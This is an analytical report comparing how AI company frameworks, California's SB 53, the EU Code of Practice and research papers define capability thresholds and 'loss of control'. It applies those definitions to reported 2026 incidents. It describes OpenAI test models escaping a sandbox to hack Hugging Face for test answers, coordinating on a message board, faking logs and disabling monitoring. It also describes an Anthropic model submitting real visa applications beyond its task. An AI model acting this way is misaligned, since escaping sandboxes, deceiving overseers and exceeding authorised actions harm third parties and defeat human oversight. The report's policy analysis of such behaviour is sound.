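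The other two companies' wording also needs checking before anyone relies on the comparison, which quotes DeepMind's framework from September 2025 and Anthropic's policy up to April 2026. Anthropic had put a newer version into effect by July 8.

### Uplift compared with what, and for whom

Uplift is a comparison, so a threshold that uses it needs a baseline. OpenAI's High level for biology compares the model's help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. DeepMind's cyber level compares attacks with and without generative AI. Similarly, SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model.

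A model's measured uplift can change greatly when the baseline is a competitor's model. Suppose a company builds a model that is as useful to an attacker as a rival's free one. Its uplift could be large compared with the tools of 2021, but it is zero compared with the rival's model. If every company used its rivals' models as the baseline, each could release a model slightly more dangerous than the last without anyone recording a large uplift. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

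The amount of uplift also depends on who receives it. For biological weapons, OpenAI's High level concerns "novice" actors, Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", and DeepMind's threshold concerns "low to medium resourced actors". Anterola and colleagues take DeepMind's wording to imply a similar level of expertise. That is a reasonable guess, but resources don't always match skill, since a virologist with no funding has few resources but is not a novice.

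### Three attempts at a common threshold

Anterola and colleagues try to write minimum thresholds that every company could accept, with each company free to set stricter ones. They make the most progress on automated AI research, which raises the worry that AI will speed up its own development.

Anthropic's threshold here is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which the paper takes as an average over a year, provided the doubling is plausibly due to automation. OpenAI's is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If "several months" means three, Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds both require 12 extra months' worth of progress. Anthropic's requires 24 months' worth in 12 months, and OpenAI's requires 15 months' worth in 3. The proposed common threshold is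 a model that causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, the score of its best model rose 16 points in the 134 days up to Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend, well short of five times.

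Outsiders can repeat this calculation for any company with published scores, which makes it an improvement on the word "substantially". But equal amounts of extra progress don't make the thresholds equivalent. If Anthropic kept up 2.7 times the trend for a year, it would gain about 20 months of extra progress. That is more than its own threshold or OpenAI's requires, but Anthropic would never cross the common one. The common threshold is narrower than Anthropic's, and it fits DeepMind's only because DeepMind's wording fits almost any number. The index also can't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues respond that faster progress increases other risks whatever causes it.

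The proposal is more tentative for cyber attacks. A model would cross the lowest threshold if it could complete the 32-step simulated attack even once within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). No model tested before 2026 had done so. Success rates keep rising as the budget grows, so a model that fails every time at 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

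Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. However, with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero no matter how many attempts fail, so one lucky attempt is still enough to meet the requirement.

Their dollar estimates are much less certain. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year in harm from cybercrime. They chose many of the inputs themselves, and the starting figure for global cybercrime, $500 billion a year, could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About 73% of the added harm comes from common fraud and malware, which defenders' own AI might partly prevent. They compare the total with the $1 billion figure in SB 53, but acknowledge that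 theirs is an annual sum over many small crimes while the law's applies to a single incident. The proposed threshold doesn't depend on these estimates.

The attempt fails in biology, although the three companies' lower thresholds have fairly similar wording. Researchers can check estimates of cyber risk against records of real breaches, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks to check against. Existing tests also measure some stages of an attack much better than others. Every stage has to succeed, so even with perfect advice on planning, an attack is no more likely to succeed than its hardest physical stage.

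Anthropic's trials come closest to measuring uplift across the whole process. Participants' raw scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Both fell just short of the doubling that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a signal. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These differences may be noise, because the samples were small and the results had no error ranges.

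The wording of a company's threshold can differ from how the company applies it. Anthropic's higher biological threshold covers significant help to threat actors such as expert-backed teams. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that, "at face value", many models already give such help. It added that this literal reading doesn't match the risks its policy is about, and that it would probably revise the wording. A mapper who relied on the text alone could conclude that Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed the threshold, although Anthropic says it had not.

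### How much harm

The frameworks also differ in how much harm they are meant to prevent.

| Document | People | Money | Must it be a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarize it | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage | – |
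| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | – |
| DeepMind's cyber threshold | "Severe scale", no number | No number | – |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, no number | No number | – |

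An attack that killed 300 people would be large enough for SB 53 but too small for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". Other harms would be large enough only for the Preparedness Framework. Ten thousand separate frauds that cost $300 billion in total would qualify, but none would come near the $1 billion that SB 53 requires from a single incident.

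The entry for the Frontier Governance Framework omits serious injuries. It introduces its figures with "including", so they may only be examples, and a risk of injuring 60 people without killing them might still count. But summaries often omit injuries. Staff of a California legislative committee described SB 53's threshold as "more than 50 deaths" in the same analysis that gave the full definition. Anterola and colleagues also omit injuries when they discuss biology.

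### How SB 53 lost its "dangerous capability"

SB 53 separately defined "dangerous capability" while it was still a bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 16 hearing, gives the definition as a foundation model's "capacity" to do any of four things, including "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of very large harm involving such a capability.

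Another document titled *SB 53* (2025), which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for the September 11 hearing, describes a revised bill that merges the two definitions. The new definition of catastrophic risk, which became law, differs from the July one in several ways.

| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Foundation models | Frontier models |
| Link to the harm | Involves a model's capacity to do something on the list | Involves a model "doing" something on the list |
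| Cyber attack | Conducting or assisting in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
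| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |

The committee presents the merger as one of several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Most of the changes in the table narrow it, but halving the number of people broadens it. The September version also excludes some risks, such as those from publicly available information and from lawful federal government activity, and it doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage.

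Removing the term probably mattered less than changing the list. According to the committee's summary of the July bill, a dangerous capability had legal consequences only as part of a catastrophic risk. The final law still requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". These developers therefore still have to assess what their models can do, but only for the harms in the new definition.

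For anyone comparing cyber thresholds, the most important change is that the final law dropped the word "assist" from its cyber clause. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious code, chooses which hospitals to attack and approves every step, and the attack causes $2 billion of damage. The July definition would have covered this because the model assisted. The final cyber clause doesn't, because people supervised the attack, although another clause might apply if, for example, the model had also evaded its developer's control. The law kept "expert-level assistance" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

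Company cyber thresholds do cover help to human attackers. DeepMind's level is about uplift, and OpenAI's High level includes automating parts of an attack that people direct. Matching either to SB 53's cyber clause in a crosswalk would create a false match. The same difference affects Anterola and colleagues' $1 billion comparison, because much of the harm they model comes from people using AI, and their summary of the law omits its human oversight condition. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is broader than the law on this point. Its cyber category includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", so it would cover the gang.

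## Loss of control

"Loss of control" concerns what a model might do when people can't direct or stop it, whereas most capability thresholds in company frameworks concern what people could do with a model. People use the phrase for anything from a coding assistant that ignores an instruction to an AI system that wipes out humanity, and official definitions differ on where in that range loss of control begins.

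### The definitions

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories to its safety and security chapter must always assess. It defines loss of control as the risk that people will lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Because of the "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough, so a model that people can shut down immediately but can't reliably direct fits the literal wording.

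The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, uses a much stricter definition. In its 2026 edition, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In the 2025 edition, the second condition was "no clear path to regaining control".

This changes which cases count, though it looks like a clarification. Suppose an AI system has spread through a country's payment network, and the only way to remove it is to switch the network off for a month. The path to regaining control is clear but extremely costly, so the case fits only the 2026 definition. Now suppose engineers spend two days with no idea how to stop a system, then find a cheap fix. The case fits the 2025 definition for those two days, but it never fits the 2026 one. The definitions therefore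 overlap, but each covers cases the other does not.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, keeps the "no clear path" condition. Its definition includes people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. It adds that control could be lost gradually as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. The 2026 International AI Safety Report limits its discussion of loss of control to the active kind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gave artificial general intelligence as an example of the systems it covered, and the 2026 version dropped the example. The Singapore and International definitions were nearly identical in 2025, but a crosswalk from that year that recorded them as equivalent would now need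 correcting.

The broadest definition is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate. It lists seven behaviors, any of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". They include behaving contrary to instructions, deviating from operators' rules, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown mechanisms. A chatbot that answers in English when its operator told it to answer only in French fits the first. The seventh covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The first six don't mention harm, though a court might take "otherwise" to mean that they also require it.

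The bill would set up a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. If the French chatbot counts as one, the likelihood is close to 100% for almost any model, and the data would be of little use to Congress.

A report on emergency preparedness by the research organization RAND defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, quote this definition in their review of the subject.

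xAI, which makes the Grok models, now uses the EU's wording, and its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from June 30, credits the Code for it. Google DeepMind's framework, as Stix and colleagues quote it, concerns whether a model has abilities that could help it "undermine human control". A model could have such abilities, and so reach the threshold, while remaining entirely under control.

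### Where they differ

| Document | Must control be hard to regain? | Must harm follow? | Systems covered | What people lose | What the term names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | No | Not in the definition | The most capable general-purpose models | The ability to direct, modify or shut down | A risk |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Yes, "extremely costly or impossible" | No | General-purpose AI | Control, not defined further | A scenario |
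| Casper and Mindermann | Yes, "no clear path" | No | "Advanced" AI | Human control | A scenario |
| Senate bill | No | Only in the last alternative | Any AI system | Obedience or working oversight | A scenario that counts as an incident |
| RAND, as Stix and colleagues quote it | Not stated | Yes | Autonomous, general-purpose AI | Oversight that constrains the system | A situation |
| xAI, June 2026 | No | Not in the definition | xAI's frontier models | The ability to direct, modify or shut down | A risk |

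A loss of control can be irreversible without hurting anyone. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the International AI Safety Report, notes that even an irreversible loss of control "is not necessarily catastrophic". For example, an AI program might copy itself from server to server forever, impossible to remove, but do no harm beyond using a little computing power. That would be a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, but not under RAND's unless the wasted computing power counts as a consequence. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so they would not have to report this one on that ground.

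The definitions in the table don't require a system to be smarter than people. Some of the literature does, according to Stix and colleagues, and some authors write specifically about superintelligence. Others, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, require only a "sufficiently capable machine".

"Control" can mean steering a system or overseeing it, and a company can do one without the other. It might record everything a model does and still be unable to make it follow instructions, or it might leave a well-behaved model running with nobody watching. Casper and Mindermann define control in their glossary as monitoring a system and intervening where needed, which combines both meanings. They warn that authors use "a variety of non-equivalent definitions" of such terms and that their definitions apply only within their document.

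The definitions also differ in whose control matters. Suppose a criminal steals a model and runs it on private servers, where it does everything the criminal asks. The developer has lost control of the model, but it isn't outside "anyone's control", so the International definition doesn't apply. The EU definition probably doesn't either, since a human can still direct the model and shut it down. The Senate bill's definition might apply, because the model is operating beyond the scope its designers intended.

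Crosswalks are especially likely to hide the difference between a risk and an event. The Code of Practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and its glossary separately defines a "systemic risk scenario" as a scenario in which such a risk might materialize. A signatory has to assess the risk even if nothing happens for years. The bill also uses the word "scenario", but there a loss-of-control scenario is one of the things that make an event an "adverse AI incident". A row that paired the Code's "loss of control" with the bill's would therefore match a possibility with an occurrence. None of the five mapping relations properly describes that pair, because they all compare sets of the same kind of thing.

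### Apollo Research's search for a definition

Stix and colleagues wanted a definition of loss of control that officials could act on. The definitions they collected from governance documents and research papers overlapped but differed on too many points to yield a common one. They had no more success when they looked at other safety-critical industries. Finally, they concentrated on the Code of Practice and the 2025 International AI Safety Report, because a wide range of experts and interested parties had negotiated both texts over several drafts.

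Even these two definitions differ on whether loss of control has already happened. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI coding tool that deleted a production database after its user had told it not to change anything. The case fits the Code's literal wording because the user couldn't reliably direct the tool, but it doesn't fit the International definition because control was easy to regain.

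Stix and colleagues don't believe the Code is meant to cover such small failures, because it classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and an essential characteristic of a systemic risk is a significant impact on the EU market. This is a good argument, and a recital in the Code strengthens it. Under the recital, signatories in doubt about the appendix that contains the definition are to interpret it in light of the severity and probability of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The same appendix lists irreversibility as only a "contributing" characteristic, so the limit depends more on the size of the harm than on whether people can undo it. A mapper who copied only the definition into a table would leave out the context that limits its scope.

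### Three degrees

Since the definitions didn't settle the matter, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for scenarios, meaning passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome. Most of the works never used the phrase "loss of control", so the reviewers kept a scenario if it could reasonably fit any one of four definitions: the Code's, the Senate bill's, the International report's or the Singapore Consensus's. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for the reviewers to estimate the economic damage.

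They sorted these into a scale of three degrees, based on severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm).

| Degree | Severity and persistence | Boundary | Scenarios out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between the other two | 8 |
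| Strict loss of control | Maximum damage, permanent | Existential catastrophe, such as human extinction | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. They use "loss of control" only for the upper two degrees, so the deleted database is only a deviation.

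They acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact and that economic damage is an imperfect stand-in for severity and persistence. Their graph has two axes that run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, calculated as follows:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A score of 100 therefore represents $550 trillion in damage. The lower boundary is 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. The nine-point gap between them represents a 21-fold difference in damage. Stix and colleagues note that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it was too uncertain, although the Singapore Consensus includes it.

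A more serious problem, noted in a footnote, is that the reviewers used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity, because the sources rarely gave enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, so the graph shows one measurement twice. The reviewers consider the two roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, which may be true, but severity and persistence can differ. The three degrees leave out severe but brief events, such as an AI trading system losing $10 billion in ten minutes before somebody switches it off, and persistent but harmless ones, such as the program that copies itself forever.

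The absence of small scenarios is also weaker evidence than Stix and colleagues suggest. They infer from it that "loss of control" doesn't refer to events below the $1.4 billion boundary. But they chose works about the implications of future AI progress, whose writers had little reason to discuss a deleted database. The scenarios show what worries those writers, who might call smaller events a loss of control too.

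The distinction between the degrees is still useful because it makes people state how bad an event they mean, but it doesn't match other scales exactly. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Level 5 means that corrective measures are ineffective and there is harm at scale "with limited containment options". Since some containment may still be possible, some Level 5 events would be bounded rather than strict. A crosswalk that paired Level 5 with strict loss of control would therefore contain a false match.

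### When a test replaces the definition

To find out whether a model has crossed a line, somebody has to turn the definition into a test, which can change the meaning again. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of AI agents, has a definition designed for measurement. An agent's run counts as a loss of control if, at some time t, three conditions hold:

1. The agent takes an action that its operator has not authorized: a_t ∉ A_auth(s_t), where s_t is the state of the environment.
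2. The action changes something observable outside the agent: Δ(s_t, a_t) ≠ ∅.
3. No safeguard interrupts the change.

Researchers can check this against records of what happened, without trusting the model's account or guessing at its intentions. However, the size of the harm and the difficulty of recovery no longer matter, so an agent that creates an empty folder where it has no permission to write gets the same label as one that shuts down a power station. An agent that ignored a shutdown command and then did nothing probably wouldn't count, although it would fit the EU definition exactly.

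xAI moved further from the ordinary meaning. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August of that year, the only numerical condition for loss of control was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when something in the prompt pressures it to lie. This separates lying from ignorance, since a model that gives the same wrong answer both times is mistaken, not dishonest.

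xAI's reasoning was that a tendency to deceive could make a loss of control more likely. That is plausible, because people can't easily oversee a system that lies to them. But MASK doesn't test whether a model would resist shutdown, copy itself to other computers or disable monitoring. A model that openly refused to be switched off could get a perfect score. A model could also fail because it gives in to pressure from a person, which is a fault, but nearly the opposite of escaping human control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, argues that the benchmark "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment".

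The threshold didn't stop the next release either. A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to the same LessWrong post. xAI justified the release by saying that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. These reasons may be sound, but they imply that a MASK score can't establish how great the risk is, as the critic argued. An agent that writes and runs code also has more ways to act without permission than a chatbot does.

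xAI has since dropped the threshold. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) extended the company's risk categories to include "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 defines it. The June 2026 version uses exactly the same definition of loss of control as the EU Code, but sets no numerical limit for it, on MASK or any other measure. It lists behavioral tests, simulated deployments in closed environments and monitoring after release, but not the results that would make xAI hold a model back. Outsiders therefore no longer have the one figure they could check a release against.

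### The same phrase in older industries

Aviation and cybersecurity have used "loss of control" for much longer, and in several senses. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. The second can happen without the first, since a drone that has lost its radio link may still follow its planned route. In cybersecurity the phrase can refer to unauthorized access to personal information, where control of the data is lost but the computers that hold it may be working normally.

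These industries have managed without a single definition. Aviation accident investigators add a qualifier, so "loss of control in flight" and "loss of control on the ground" are separate categories. Elsewhere, the subject of the document usually makes the meaning clear, as in a rule about data breaches. AI frameworks lack that advantage because the EU Code, SB 53 and a company's own policy can all apply to the same model at the same time. A person comparing them may have only the shared phrase to go by.

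## One incident under several definitions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many people would call this a loss of control. Whether it formally counts as one, and whether OpenAI had to report it, depends on which document's definitions and rules apply.

### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such behavior and was running the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models reached the internet anyway and went looking for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. They got into parts of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's live service, and into accounts on several other online services. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions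 between July 9 and July 13. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, repeats that figure.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose models were behind it, and disclosed the breach on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that week that it was still unclear whether the models had taken customers' or partners' data. No one was physically injured, and the known financial harm was limited.

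In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published an independent investigation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a message board they could use to contact one another, and that 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

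### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models. There are four kinds:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
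3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

The law doesn't define "loss of control".

California's Office of Emergency Services decided the event was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". As quoted by the site, neither of them went through the four kinds to explain the decision.

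*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through all four categories. The first three require actual harm, and this event didn't cause enough of it, or the right kind. The fourth, deception, requires three conditions to hold together. The first was uncertain, because in July the public didn't know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The second was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception. Arnold and Llerena consider the third, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet, since an event with limited costs and no injuries is far less severe than mass death or a billion dollars of damage.

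The faked logs make the first condition easier to meet, but they became public only after that article and Snow's testimony. The third condition also seems closer to being met than Arnold and Llerena suggest. Catastrophic risk in SB 53 includes very large harm from a model's unsupervised cyberattack, or from a model that evades its developer's control. OpenAI's models did both, but they didn't cause harm on that scale, and a break-in to find test answers is only weak evidence that they soon would. The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but whether the incident meets the deception clause is uncertain enough that the state's general reason doesn't settle the question.

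Arnold and Llerena also object that the clause requires a developer to establish that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased before it has any duty to report, although the purpose of a report is to find such things out. The report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, so a broader duty would add little work. The spokesperson's worry about routine cybersecurity incidents is reasonable, but a definition could cover break-ins carried out by a company's models without covering every break-in at an AI company.

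New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. A crosswalk could record all three definitions as exact matches, and the doubt about the deception clause would apply in all three states.

OpenAI has since disclosed an incident that may fit that clause better. According to California's lawsuit, as recounted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened in ordinary work, the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply. It would still be unclear whether the agents deceived anyone and whether the episode demonstrates greater catastrophic risk.

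### Calls to change the law

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED soon after the incident that he still thought the law was strong but didn't consider the work finished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, would have covered the incident "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed that bill in 2024. His office responded that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

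OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on August 21 to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and put that party's confidential information at risk. The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition because "could" means no one has to prove that the models took anything confidential.

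Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thinks the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find the new safeguards harder to afford. That would be a reason to examine the proposal's details closely, but it wouldn't mean the gap in the law is imaginary.

The proposed definition is narrower than the test OpenAI applied when it decided whom to notify. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 third parties by September 30. It notified them if a model had bypassed their security controls or might have made an online service less available, and in other cases where misaligned behavior had negatively affected their websites or services. OpenAI would therefore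 have notified a company if a model had overloaded its website without getting past its security, but this wouldn't be a serious incident under OpenAI's proposal.

California doesn't appear to have amended SB 53 since the incident. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on implementing the law, came out on November 10. Its summary mentions no amendment and still lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California "will need to" do.

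Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that its practices are a public nuisance and its safety promises are deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. California can therefore sue over an event that falls below its own reporting threshold. The complaint also uses "loss of control" more loosely than SB 53 does. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes its warning that any product relying on a computer or the internet could be at risk in "a future loss-of-control event", with no mention of injury. Elsewhere the complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

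### The same event under other definitions

The EU also has a reporting category called a "serious incident". The AI Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, which aren't on the Act's list as such.

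The table compares the event with the wording of each definition, regardless of whether the document was binding on OpenAI at the time. The Senate bill, for example, was not. California's verdict is the only official one.

| Definition | Does the event fit? | Deciding point | Status of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incident as a whole | No | "Did not meet the threshold" | Official, Office of Emergency Services |
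| SB 53, loss-of-control clause | No | Nobody died or was injured | Author's reading |
| SB 53, deception clause | Unclear | Whether the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Author's reading; Arnold and Llerena also find it unclear |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Probably not | No listed harm is known, but a leak of personal data could change this | Author's reading |
| Code of Practice, deadlines for serious incidents | Probably | A model caused a serious cybersecurity breach | Author's reading |
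| Code of Practice, loss-of-control risk | Yes, as evidence of the risk | OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the models | Author's reading |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | Regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly | Author's reading |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | The models operated beyond their intended scope | Author's reading |
| Apollo Research's degrees | A deviation, so not a loss of control | No sign of damage near $1.4 billion | Author's reading |

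The difference between the two European rows on serious incidents is the most surprising, because the Code exists to help companies comply with the Act. A company that checked only the Act's list might conclude it had nothing to report, while one that checked only the Code's deadlines might start preparing a report due within five days.

The incident seems to meet only part of the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. Hugging Face shut the models out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, so for a time nobody who could have switched them off knew there was a reason to. In that sense they were outside anyone's control. But the definition also depends on how hard it is to regain control, and there is no sign that stopping the models was difficult once OpenAI knew.

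Small differences in the facts would change the answers in some rows but not others. Suppose the models had behaved the same way, but the break-in had also disrupted a clinic's software and caused a minor injury to one patient. SB 53's loss-of-control clause would then probably apply, and OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the incident. The answer under the International report's definition would still be no, and Apollo Research would still call the event a deviation.

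### How summaries lose the deciding words

Few people read the statute itself, and published summaries of its reporting duty often leave out the words on which this case depends.

| Account | How it describes reportable incidents | Difference from the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Press release on Wiener's California Senate site | Gives "loss of model control" as an example | No death or injury required |
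| Quiroz-Gutierrez | Unauthorized access or loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages" | Adds damage; omits deception |
| Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm | The first three kinds | Omits deception; gives the duty only to large developers |
| KQED | Incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm | Omits deception |
| California Assembly background paper | Death, bodily injury, or more than $1 billion in damages | Omits deception |

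The press release seems to describe an earlier version of the bill, so it may have been a fair summary at the time. Anyone who relies on it now would conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. Quiroz-Gutierrez's version could lead to the same conclusion, because dealing with a break-in costs money, but the enacted clause on loss of control doesn't count financial damage.

The accounts that omit deception mislead in the other direction, by making the incident look plainly unreportable when one clause of the law leaves room for argument. The Assembly's paper is the most consequential of them because its staff wrote it for the hearing at which Snow testified. Legislators who relied on it would not have known to ask him about deception.

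The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception clause and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. It is much narrower than KQED suggests in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If a model injured somebody during a hacking test, the loss-of-control clause would still apply.

Lawyers' summaries can also mix up the definitions. Goodwin's description of the reporting duty quotes words that match the broader definition in SB 53's whistleblower provisions. By contrast, Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) uses only a few extra words to keep the condition that a loss of control must cause death or bodily injury.

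### Twenty visa applications

The definitions split differently on a much smaller case from Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

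This incident doesn't come close to any of SB 53's first three kinds, and Hoefer's account mentions no deception. OpenAI's proposed amendment wouldn't cover it either, because a website that accepts applications from the public has no security controls for an applicant to bypass. But 20 times over several months, the model did something to an outside organization that its operator hadn't asked for. The incident easily fits the Senate bill's definition. It also fits the literal wording of the Code's definition, because Anthropic couldn't reliably direct the model.

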